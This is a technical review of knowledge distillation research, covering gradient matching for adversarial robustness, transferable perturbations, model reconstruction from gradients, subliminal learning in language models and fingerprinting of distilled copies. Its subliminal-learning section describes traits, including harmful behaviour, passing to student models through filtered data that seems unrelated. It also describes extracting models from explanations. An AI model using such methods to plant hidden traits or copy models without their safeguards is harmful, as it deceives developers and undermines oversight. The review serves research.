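Derivatives largely determine how a network responds to small perturbations, so a student might become robust by imitating a robust teacher's gradients. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, tried this without showing the student any perturbed images. They took an adversarially trained network, retrained its last layer for the new task, and trained a student with the loss

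L_labels + λ₁L_disc + λ₂‖g_S − g_T‖²,

where g_S and g_T are the input gradients of the two networks' classification losses. The middle term comes from a *discriminator*, an extra network that learns to tell the teacher's gradients from the student's, while the student learns to make them indistinguishable. The discriminator looks at one gradient at a time, so it can teach the student the general appearance of the teacher's gradients. Only the last term compares the two gradients for the same image.

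The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. One teacher originally learned handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other learned TinyImagenet.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | Clean images | 10 PGD steps | 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients matched to the MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% |
| Gradients matched to the TinyImagenet teacher | 88.7% | 47.6% | 45.1% |
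| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

The student of the TinyImagenet teacher had 43.0% accuracy after 100 PGD steps, close to the adversarially trained network's 45.3%. The result with the MNIST teacher is less certain, because accuracy fell by 13 points between 10 and 20 steps and Chan and colleagues don't report a longer attack on that student. Another student's accuracy fell from 32.4% after 20 steps to 18.7% after 100, so some of the apparent robustness may only mean that the attack needed more steps.

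The student probably gained a general property of robust gradients, such as their smoothness, from its robust MNIST teacher. Copying the teacher's answers could not have produced these results, because the teacher, with its last layer retrained, classified only 33.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and almost none after an attack.

On CIFAR-100, Chan and colleagues removed each of the two gradient terms in turn: the squared difference between gradients and the discriminator. Accuracy after 20 PGD steps was 21.7% with both terms, 16.0% without the squared difference and 3.9% without the discriminator, so penalising the squared difference alone did very little. Adversarial training reached 23.5%.

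### Recovering gradients from output differences

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, get around this difficulty by never computing the gradients they match. They perturb an image by δ in one direction and by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the network is nearly linear over that distance,

f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) ≈ 2J(x)δ.

Taking the difference cancels the output at x and the leading effect of curvature. The added loss compares the student's difference with the teacher's. Because δ is the adversarial perturbation from the current training step, it changes as the student learns, and the loss compares the Jacobians along directions that matter for robustness.

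The linear approximation suits adversarially trained networks. In three robust teachers, it missed only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output for random changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. This share grew steadily during standard training.

Lee and colleagues added their loss to several methods that distil a robust teacher's outputs. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy is the share of images classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with perturbations of at most 8/255. The teacher's robust accuracy was 38.8%.

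| Distillation method | Robust accuracy | With gradient term | Gradient agreement with teacher | With gradient term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 24.8% | 28.8% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| RSLAD | 26.8% | 29.8% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| AdaAD | 28.1% | 30.3% | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on clean images stayed the same or rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, with a different teacher, the gains were smaller, and the best student improved from 52.8% to 54.0%.

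Part of the gain might come from making the student's outputs flatter around each image, which doesn't require a teacher. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the teacher's output difference with zero. Adding this version to ARD gave a robust accuracy of about 26%, compared with 28.8% with the teacher's real differences. The teacher's gradients therefore contain useful information beyond their small size.

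Matching the gradients directly again failed. Across a wide range of weights for the direct loss, robust accuracy never rose above 25.3%, and very large weights reduced clean accuracy from about 61% to 43%. Larger weights reduced the Euclidean distance between the student's and teacher's gradients from 0.142 to about 0.104, but the cosine similarity stayed near 0.44. The student's gradients had therefore probably become shorter without turning towards the teacher's, so distance alone is a poor measure of whether gradient matching has worked.

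They also measured students that never used the teacher. On CIFAR-100, an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 had a gradient agreement of 0.41 with the same teacher. Distillation with ARD raised this to 0.45, and adding the gradient term raised it to 0.53. Most of the final agreement was present without distillation, so it is unclear how much of what the student matched is specific to that teacher. The 0.41 is also well above the 0.08 to 0.26 measured between standard networks, so robust networks seem to have more similar gradients.

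A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested many teachers and found that some of the most robust ones gave poor results. Sorting the teachers by architecture revealed no consistent trend, so a gap in capacity between teacher and student could not fully explain the failures. The paper instead examines properties such as whether perturbations transfer between student and teacher.

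*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyzes a theoretical model in which the teacher uses a robust feature that the student cannot represent. The teacher is excellent by itself, but distillation fails because the teacher's outputs push the student to fit something it cannot learn. Both papers concern the distillation of outputs, but the same mismatch could plausibly affect gradients, since part of the teacher's gradient would come from a feature the student lacks.

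### Distilling an ensemble through one teacher's gradient

Transfer between teachers becomes an advantage when distilling several at once. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that an ensemble works well because its members make different errors. But the members give nearly identical answers on the training images, so a student that imitates them there learns little about how they differ.

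To bring out the differences, Nam and colleagues pick one teacher T at random, draw a random vector w with one entry per class, and move the input x a small step along the gradient of w·T(x). They then train the student on all the teachers' outputs at the new input. The student has one sub-network per teacher, and the sub-networks share most of their weights.

Computing a separate step for every teacher would be slow. Using one teacher's step for all of them relies on an explicit assumption, that for any two teachers

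J₁ ≈ R J₂

for some matrix R. Each row of one teacher's Jacobian is then roughly a mixture of the rows of the other's. Since wᵀJ₁ ≈ (Rᵀw)ᵀJ₂, a step that pushes the first teacher's outputs towards w pushes the second's towards Rᵀw. The step affects both teachers, but in different ways, which is what the student needs to see. The assumption is weaker than high gradient agreement, because corresponding rows can differ as long as the two sets of rows cover similar directions.

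Steps along the gradients of an external network, trained like the teachers but not part of the ensemble, also made the teachers disagree more. A student trained with these steps matched the ensemble's Jacobians much better than students trained with Gaussian noise or no perturbation, even though it was not imitating the external network.

On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of four large networks reached 82.5% accuracy. Students with a quarter as many weights reached 80.5% with ordinary distillation, 80.4% with added Gaussian noise and 81.9% with the gradient steps. The quality of the student's probabilities matched that of an ensemble of about 3.3 networks with the gradient steps, compared with 1.6 for ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-10, the gradient steps improved the probabilities but not the accuracy.

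Gaussian noise also hardly improved the match between Jacobians, although in theory it should have the same effect as Jacobian matching. Nam and colleagues point out that images probably occupy few of the available dimensions, so most random directions lead away from what the networks have learned about. Steps along a teacher's gradient make better use of each training image.

Some gradient directions hurt distillation. Replacing the random vector with an ordinary untargeted attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 93.3%, below the 94.0% achieved by distillation without perturbations. An attack is designed to make the teachers' outputs worse, and the student then learns from those outputs.

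### Which cues the student inherits

A student can match its teacher's outputs while relying on different cues. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, a student that responds to the grass can match the outputs of a teacher that responds to the cow. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested whether Jacobian matching makes the student rely on the same cues as its teacher.

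They describe each input as x = g(z), where z is a list of underlying properties, such as an object's shape and its background. A model f uses the *mechanism* I, a subset of these properties, on an example z if

f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that agrees with z on I.

A subset I meets the definition if changing everything outside it leaves the prediction unchanged. Any larger subset that contains I also meets it, so the informative mechanism is the smallest subset that does. Two models are mechanistically similar if the same changes leave both models' predictions unchanged.

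For images, Wu and colleagues joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to a FashionMNIST picture with the same class number. They also covered part of the photograph with a box of random pixels, whose position depended on the class. The photograph, the clothing and the box are three separate cues to the label, and a dataset can contain any of the seven combinations with at least one cue. They trained a teacher and a student on each of the 49 possible pairs of these combinations, and tested them on all seven kinds of data, with three seeds. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, and the student learned only from the teacher, without labels.

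With ordinary distillation, the student favoured the simplest cue. When the box was in both datasets, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and neglected the photograph. The student could also learn a cue that was absent from its teacher's data. If the teacher relied on the box and the student's data contained both box and clothing, the teacher's answers were correct, so the student could learn to predict them from the clothing.

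With the Jacobian loss added, the student learned less about cues that appeared only in its own data, and was more likely to acquire a cue that the teacher had learned but that was absent or only partly present in the student's data. One would expect this from the derivatives. If the teacher ignores the clothing, its derivatives for those pixels are small, so the loss penalises a student that responds to them. The derivatives are larger when the teacher uses the clothing, and they can inform the student even if the clothing does not predict the label in the student's data.

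However, the effects were subtle and varied in direction. The clearest changes, of at least two standard deviations, occurred mostly when the two datasets had little in common. The student's output probabilities moved closer to the teacher's when the datasets contained the same cues, but further away when they contained different ones. The effects may have been weak because Wu and colleagues matched the Jacobians of probabilities, which shrink towards zero when a network is confident.

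They also tried matching the hidden representations in the layer before the outputs. This brought the student's probabilities closest to the teacher's, but it lowered the accuracy the student reached within the fixed training time by around 40%.

The second dataset consists of strings of bits. A control bit selects one of several groups of bits, and the label is the parity of that group (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). Computing this parity is the hard task. The simple task is to compute the parity of a few other bits, which matches the label in some share of the student's examples. Only the hard task predicted the label in the teacher's training data and in the test data.

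Students learned the hard task if some of their examples lacked the simple cue, but they took longer as the cue became more common. The Jacobian loss reduced the number of training steps needed, which was its clearest benefit in the study. Wu and colleagues conclude that Jacobian matching is most useful when the teacher's data is cleaner than the student's, though they warn against generalising from these datasets.

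When the simple cue was present in every example, the student never learned the hard task, even with the Jacobian loss. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change to a bit, but the inputs are all zeros and ones, so the only change that matters for parity is a flip, which need not have a similar effect. A teacher that ignores the simple bits should have small derivatives for them, but matching those derivatives need not stop the student from relying on the bits.

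## What transferable perturbations can and cannot teach about one teacher

A student that matches its teacher's Jacobian may have copied something particular to that teacher, or it may only have learned what any network learns from the same task. The findings on transfer and gradient agreement suggest that much of the match means only that both networks know the task. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

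1. A signal teaches a student about one particular teacher only if the student would not have learned the same thing from the task data alone.
2. The part of a perturbation or Jacobian that transfers is what networks already learn from the task data, without any teacher.
3. So agreement on that part is no sign that the student copied the teacher's own way of solving the task.

Separate lines of research support the premises, but no single publication seems to state the argument in full.

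For small perturbations, the second premise follows from splitting each network's gradient into a shared component c and a model-specific component r. A perturbation δ changes an independently trained target's score by about c·δ + r·δ, where r belongs to the target. Over many such targets r averages to zero, so the average change is about c·δ, and the part of δ that fits only the source network contributes nothing to it.

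The first premise needs care when data is scarce. With five images per class, a student network in Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments gained 6.4 points of accuracy from its teacher's Jacobian. It couldn't have learned as much from so few images alone, even if everything it gained was common to all good networks. But it could probably have learned the same from another teacher trained on the same data with a different seed. A gain in accuracy shows that the student learned through its teacher, but not that it learned something about that particular teacher. The right comparison therefore includes what the student could have learned from other teachers, as well as from the task data.

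### Subtracting what a reference model already shares

A raw similarity score doesn't separate copying from common knowledge of the task. For that one needs a reference model. Let a be the student's gradient agreement with the teacher, and ρ the reference model's agreement with the same teacher. The *excess agreement* is

e = (a − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

The excess is 0 if the student is no closer to the teacher than the reference model is, and 1 if the student's gradients point in exactly the same direction as the teacher's. With a = 0.60 and ρ = 0.26, the excess is 0.34/0.74, or 0.46. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, has the same form.

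The split into components gives this number a direct meaning. Scale all gradients to length 1, and suppose that the shared component makes up a fraction ρ of the squared length in every network. The shared components of student and teacher then contribute ρ to their cosine, and the model-specific components contribute 1 − ρ times the cosine between them. If that last cosine is e, the total is

a = ρ + (1 − ρ)e,

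and solving for e gives the formula above. An excess of 0.46 thus means that the student's model-specific component has a cosine of 0.46 with the teacher's.

The correction can be large. For Lee and colleagues' MobileNetV2 student, ρ is 0.41, so the excess agreement is only 0.07 after ordinary robust distillation (a = 0.45) and 0.20 with their added gradient term (a = 0.53).

However, the formula is misleading if distillation changes the relative size of the shared component. Suppose a student's gradient consists of the shared component alone. Its cosine with the teacher is then √0.26, or 0.51, and the formula gives an excess of 0.34, even though the student has copied nothing from the teacher's model-specific component. A student distilled from an ensemble, which averages out much of the noise, might well move in this direction. One can detect this by measuring the student's cosine with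 other networks trained in the same way as the teacher. In this example, that cosine would also be 0.51, so the student is no closer to its own teacher than to the others.

The nearest published precedent for such a control is *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025). It compares teachers' outputs with those of distilled students and two controls. One control is an independently trained network with the teacher's initial weights but a different data order, and the other is a student whose "teacher" assigns every class the same probability. Distilled students were sometimes more similar to their teachers than the controls were, but the difference was often marginal and varied between datasets. Since the difference was often marginal even for outputs, which distillation matches directly, high raw agreement between gradients deserves at least as much suspicion.

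### Learning from a teacher's mistakes

Ilyas and colleagues took the success of training on mislabelled, perturbed images as evidence that the data contain useful features. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, interpreted this success as an indirect form of distillation. A trained network determines which perturbation goes with which label, so the training set contains information about that network.

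To show that the perturbations are unnecessary, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs (passes through the data), reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He labelled the 50,000 training images with this network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new ResNet-18, trained from scratch on these unaltered but wrongly labelled images, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

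He then trained a small network to 99.1% accuracy on MNIST digits and used it to label the pictures of clothing in FashionMNIST. The labels make no sense to a person, since a dress may be labeled an "8". A new network trained on these labeled pictures reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits. Rescaling the clothing images with the mean and variance of the digits raised this to 94.5%.

The last student was trained without any images of digits, so everything it learned about them came from its teacher. But it could probably have learned much the same from another accurate digit classifier. Testing whether it also picked up anything peculiar to its teacher would require comparing its mistakes with those of its teacher and of another digit classifier. Wallace reports only the student's accuracy on the true labels.

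A small two-dimensional example comes closer to testing this. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a network to reproduce all of them, and then trained a second network only on adversarial examples of the first. The second network classified 23 of the original points correctly. Guessing would do this well about one time in a hundred. With random labels there is no general rule to learn, so the second network must have recovered part of the first network's decision boundary. But this is a single example with very few points.

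Engstrom and colleagues reply that their experiments work across different architectures, so the student cannot be copying the teacher's weights. This leaves their original explanation, that the student learns to use the same features as its teacher. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A student trained on this mistake learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true in the test images.

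They also argue that not every large set of labels consistent with a network is enough to recover it. A linear classifier is determined by about as many points as it has input dimensions, but a deep network can fit far more points in many different ways. They cite Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations as a counterexample. The labels on those perturbed images also agree with the attacked network, but a new network fitted them by following the images' visible content. A student may therefore fit its teacher's labels without imitating the teacher on other inputs.

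The two readings are compatible, because distillation can be the way useful features reached the student. Features that came from the data would also be available from other networks, so on Engstrom and colleagues' reading, these experiments mostly support the second premise.

### How much of a perturbation comes from the training data

The theory of learning from perturbations makes this more precise. Kumano and colleagues start from a result about networks with one hidden layer, trained for a long time on images that are nearly perpendicular to one another as vectors. Such a network has a linear decision boundary, and an L2 perturbation of it points along

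Σₖ λₖ yₖ xₖ,

where the xₖ are the training images, the yₖ are their labels (+1 or −1), and the weights λₖ are all positive. The perturbation looks like noise but is a sum of the whole training set.

If the training images are perpendicular, two such sums over the same images always have a positive dot product, because each yₖ is multiplied by itself. For example, with three images of length 1, weights of (1, 1, 2) in one network and (2, 1, 1) in the other give a cosine of 5/6, or 0.83. But if the two networks learn from separate images, all perpendicular to each other, the dot product is zero. Perturbations do transfer between networks trained on separate sets of digits, so real images must have more in common than this theory allows.

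*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* gives a version for very wide networks that drops the condition on the images. In this version, a perturbation points along a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder. With the simplest loss, the coefficients in the sum are averages over all possible initial network weights, so they are the same for every seed. The sum therefore corresponds to the shared component, and the remainder to the model-specific one. The sum can grow with training time and with the square root of the number of input dimensions, while the remainder stays about the same size.

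This theory predicts that well-trained wide networks have almost identical gradients, but measured cosine similarities between the gradients of standard image classifiers are only about 0.08 to 0.26. A likely reason is that the theory requires width to grow with the square of the input dimension. For a CIFAR image, that square is about 9.4 million. Real networks have far fewer units per layer, and their internal features change during training, which the theory rules out.

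The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, a student trained only on perturbations gives the same answers as the teacher, even though the two start from independent weights. The conditions involve functions computed from the training data, and the student and teacher agree because both follow those functions. An independently trained network that followed them would give the same answers, so this agreement does not show that the student copied the teacher. The guarantee excludes inputs close to the decision boundary, where the rest of a network's output can determine the answer, so those inputs are a better place to look for a particular teacher's influence.

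Kumano and colleagues also put perturbations on pure noise, so the student never trained on a real image. The table shows the student's accuracy on real test images for L2 perturbations. Chance is 10%.

| Dataset | Perturbed images, random labels | Perturbed images, shifted labels | Perturbed noise, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
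| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

On CIFAR-10 the student learned nothing from perturbed noise. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too different from photographs for this to work.

Another of their experiments shows that perturbations can reveal a teacher's training set. They trained a teacher on random points with random labels, then trained a student on 10,000 other random points with the teacher's perturbations added. In 10,000 dimensions, the student correctly labeled 99% of the teacher's training points. Its accuracy was 63% in 100 dimensions and about 50% without perturbations. Because the labels were random, no network could have learned them from other samples of the same kind of data. But a network with a different seed trained on the same labeled points would also have learned them. What counts as shared therefore depends on the reference models, and in particular on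 whether they were trained on the same examples as the teacher.

Perturbations can carry information even about a network that has learned nothing. According to *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, a linear classifier can sort a two-layer network's perturbations by label when the network's weights are random or close to it. A classifier trained on the perturbations of training images also sorts those of test images. The attacker differentiates a loss that depends on the label, and the random weights turn the label into a consistent pixel pattern specific to that network. A student's success at classifying perturbations is therefore evidence of useful features only if the student also succeeds on clean images.

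### Recovering a network from its exact gradients

Exact gradients contain the model-specific component as well as the shared one, and enough of them can identify a network completely. The gradient of a linear model w·x is w itself, so a single gradient reveals all the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks of the form

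f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

with h hidden units. The gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps where a hidden unit switches on or off. Their algorithm searches along a random line for two nearby points with different gradients, and the difference between those gradients is one unit's weight vector, up to its sign.

The function f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − 3 max(x₂, 0) has gradient (2, 0) at (1, −1) and (2, −3) at (1, 1). The difference, (0, −3), comes from the second unit. A unit −3 max(−x₂, 0) switching off between the two points would produce the same jump, so the algorithm uses some function values to distinguish the two cases.

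If the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, about h log h queries are enough to recover a network that computes exactly the same function. Using only labels or output values takes on the order of d·h queries for d input dimensions. With h = 100 hidden units and d = 784 pixels, that is roughly 460 queries compared with 78,400, ignoring constant factors.

This is consistent with the argument about transferable perturbations, which concerns only what transfers. A student that reproduced the teacher's gradients everywhere would have an excess agreement of 1. However, the theorem applies to small networks with exact answers, not to students that match Jacobians only approximately. Wu and colleagues found that such matching had subtle and inconsistent effects on which cues the student used.

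For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a new network to match the gradients as well as the outputs. On MNIST, a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for outputs alone. For VGG11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. This was also true when a VGG11 imitated a ResNet-18, but gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 imitated a VGG11.

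These experiments measure how well the student classifies test images, not how closely it agrees with the teacher. The teacher counts as reconstructed once the student is about as accurate, but an independently trained network can also be that accurate, so the student may have learned more about digits than about the teacher. Consistent with this, replacing each gradient with its SmoothGrad average made practically no difference, even though the averaging removes some of the fine detail that distinguishes one network from another.

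Later work has made more direct use of gradients. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, describes MEGEX, a method that copies a model without any of its training data. Earlier methods of this kind estimated the model's gradients from many predictions, whereas MEGEX takes them from the explanations. In the setting its proof covers, the copy's training step is the same as it would be if the attacker had the model itself.

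### Seed noise and consequences of training

Whether a student benefits from copying the model-specific component depends on where that component comes from. If it comes only from the random seed, it would be useful only for identifying the teacher. Copying it probably does not improve the student's accuracy and may reduce it. Wang, Siskind and Wang found that networks whose gradients were closer to the mean direction had lower test loss.

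But a teacher can also differ from reference models because of its training data. If its training images contained a box of pixels that gave away the class, the teacher relies on the box, and a network trained on ordinary images does not. This difference matters to anyone who uses the student. Comparing the teacher with ordinary reference models does not separate this effect from seed noise, because both add to the excess agreement. To separate them, one can train several teachers on the same unusual data with different seeds. Whatever these teachers share with one another but not with ordinary networks is an effect of the data.

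A teacher's derivatives may therefore still be useful as a training signal. The argument covers only the transferable part and leaves open whether a given method also passes on the rest. Experiments with language models show that a student can acquire a teacher's distinctive trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can acquire its teacher's traits from data that doesn't mention them. In the best-known experiment, they told a model in its instructions that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not just numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. Preferences for other animals and for trees, and even harmful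 behaviour, passed from teacher to student in a similar way.

The effect nearly vanished when the student came from a different base model. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. The signal is almost the opposite of a transferable perturbation, because it affects models that start from the same weights as the teacher. It also changes the student in a way that ordinary training on numbers would not.

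A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher begins with weights θ₀ and takes one small gradient step, Δ = −η∇L, to reduce a loss L that expresses the trait. Let K be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on some unrelated input with respect to the weights (not the input). On that input the teacher's outputs change by about KΔ. A student that also starts at θ₀ and takes a small step to imitate these outputs changes its weights by αKᵀKΔ, where α is its step size. Its loss on the trait then changes by about

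∇L · (αKᵀKΔ) = −(α/η)‖KΔ‖²,

which is never positive. Imitating the teacher on any input at all therefore moves the student towards the trait, or at worst leaves it where it was.

With different initial weights, the student has a different K and a different ∇L, so the change can have either sign. For example, suppose a model has two weights, p and q, an owl score of p, and a number score of p + q. A teacher that raises p raises both scores. A student that copies the higher number score raises both p and q, so its owl score rises too. If the student's number score were −p + q instead, copying the same increase would lower p and therefore its owl score.

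*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also traces the effect to the teacher and student starting with identical weight derivatives. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues covers a single step, in which the student learns from the teacher's exact, unfiltered outputs. They agreed in an online discussion that the theorem is fairly limited and that they would not have predicted their experimental results from it alone. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence from small MNIST networks that the student's updates continue to favour the trait over many steps.

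In language models, the trait seems to take a simple form. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden activations. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a closely aligned vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed over half of the acquired preference.

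Such a vector produces a liking for cats, which means the same thing in any model, but it also has effects specific to one model, such as slight changes in which numbers it produces. Blank and colleagues tested this by giving each of two models, OLMo and Qwen, its own vector for the same trait. This usually made a model better at predicting number lists it had written under the instruction. But adding OLMo's vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists, so the same preference affected the two models' numbers differently.

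Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on context. In one set of students, the preference for wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only to 12.9% with an empty one.

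### Students built on a different model

Later experiments show that shared initial weights greatly strengthen the effect but are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models whose initial weights and training data order they could vary separately. They gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on filtered numbers the teachers had written. Control students learned from numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

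| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance. But between unrelated models the gains are small even in the runs that worked, and the largest gains in Pythia often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights, so LoRA is not always necessary, though it may still matter in the larger models that Nief and colleagues studied. Claims that teacher and student must share their initial weights, as in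 *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), are now too strong.

The gap is similar in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same one million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

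Some of the signal may cross between models because part of it is very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number. When the student was based on the teacher's own model, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

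The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, and preferences passed between different models about as well as within one. These probabilities partly reveal the trait because they include those of the animal names, even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss, the effect fell sharply, and almost none of it passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

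Ordinary text can also carry a trait to unrelated models. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma model answered general questions while favouring a subject such as New York City, Stalin or Catholicism. Keyword filters and a second language model then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preferences, apparently about as strongly as Gemma students. They sometimes preferred a related subject instead, such as Lenin rather than Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy rather than Catholicism.

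Some commenters on that post objected to calling this subliminal because the answers contained real associations. For instance, the teacher that favoured the United Kingdom compared winter to "a grey, tweed cloak". When one commenter showed Claude Opus 4.5 a sample of each dataset with the most obvious answers removed, it identified two of the five subjects and guessed Russia for Stalin. Different models can learn from such text because they have all learned roughly the same associations, such as the one between tweed and Britain.

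These preferences show that a signal can convey something specific to one teacher even when unrelated students can learn from it. The students learned a general association, but models that never trained on the teacher's answers did not acquire the preference, and neither did students trained on clean control data. A transferable perturbation, by contrast, works on networks that had no contact with the teacher. A test of whether a trait is specific to a teacher therefore has to include models that never learned from that teacher.

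## Perturbations as evidence that one model was distilled from another

A distilled copy learns from its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, whereas a reference model learns from correct labels. The copy should therefore inherit some errors that are particular to its teacher. To test for this, a developer finds inputs on which its own model makes unusual errors, keeps them secret, and later checks whether a suspect model makes the same errors. Researchers call these inputs a *fingerprint*. Developers want these tests because unauthorised distillation often breaks their terms of use and can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

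### Whether students inherit their teacher's weaknesses

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) tested whether ImageNet images perturbed to fool a teacher also fooled students distilled from it. They did so 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method, and fooled an independently trained student less often. The distilled students had learned to match only the teacher's output probabilities or one of its intermediate layers, without using its gradients. Distillation did not make them more vulnerable to attacks in general, so they seem to have inherited some of the teacher's specific weaknesses.

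However, a distilled student does not always inherit its teacher's vulnerability to perturbations. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student was a ResNet18, the teacher's perturbations fooled the distilled student about as often as they fooled an independently trained one.

Errors that the task would never produce are easier to trace. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, the teacher was a small language model trained on Shakespeare's text with every "the" changed to "tha". Its students predicted "tha" more often than control models did. A reference model would not normally learn this error, but the developer had to plant it before training the teacher. A fingerprint made from perturbations has to rely on errors the teacher already makes, many of which reference models also make.

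### What one successful perturbation is worth

Bayes' rule says how much a successful perturbation should change a developer's mind:

odds after = odds before × (success rate on copies / success rate on reference models).

Suppose a teacher's perturbations make 80% of distilled copies output the attacker's chosen class. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary PGD perturbations did this to an independently trained network on 52% of images. One success then multiplies the odds of distillation by 80/52, or about 1.5. If the developer initially put the chance of copying at 10%, it rises to about 15%.

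Repeating the test adds less evidence than it would if the results were independent. With independent results, ten successes out of ten would multiply the odds by 1.54¹⁰, or about 74, and raise the chance of distillation from 10% to 89%. But the results are correlated, because many of the perturbations will succeed on a reference model whose decision boundaries lie close to the inputs, or that happens to resemble the teacher.

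This kind of correlation can limit the evidence no matter how many perturbations the developer tries. Suppose the 52% is an average over two equally common kinds of reference model, and the perturbations fool one kind 80% of the time and the other 24%. A suspect fooled by 800 of 1,000 perturbations is certainly not of the second kind, but it could still be either a copy or a reference model of the first kind, so the odds that it is a copy have only doubled. The developer therefore has to train several reference models to find out how much success rates vary among them.

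Perturbations that rarely work on independently trained reference models would be better evidence of distillation, but only if they still work on distilled copies. A perturbation that fails on the reference models may also fail on the copies.

### Fingerprints near the decision boundary

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, built a fingerprint from points near the teacher's decision boundary. They reasoned that almost every accurate model gives the same label to a point far from the boundary, while the slightest change to the model can change the label of a point exactly on it. Points a short distance away should therefore be distinctive and fairly stable. The method doesn't modify the teacher, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy.

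Cao and colleagues designed IPGuard to recognise stolen models that the thief had fine-tuned, partly retrained or compressed. It did so on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without flagging dozens of unrelated classifiers. However, all the stolen models started from the original model's weights. A distilled copy usually starts from new weights, and its decision boundary may match the original's only roughly.

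Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum later tried the method on distilled copies, in the study that introduced conferrable examples. The boundary points succeeded in 17.6% of trials with distilled copies and 16.3% with reference models, so one success multiplies the odds that a model is a copy by only 1.08. The points rarely succeed on reference models, as a fingerprint requires, but they succeed almost as rarely on copies. Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations might have the same problem.

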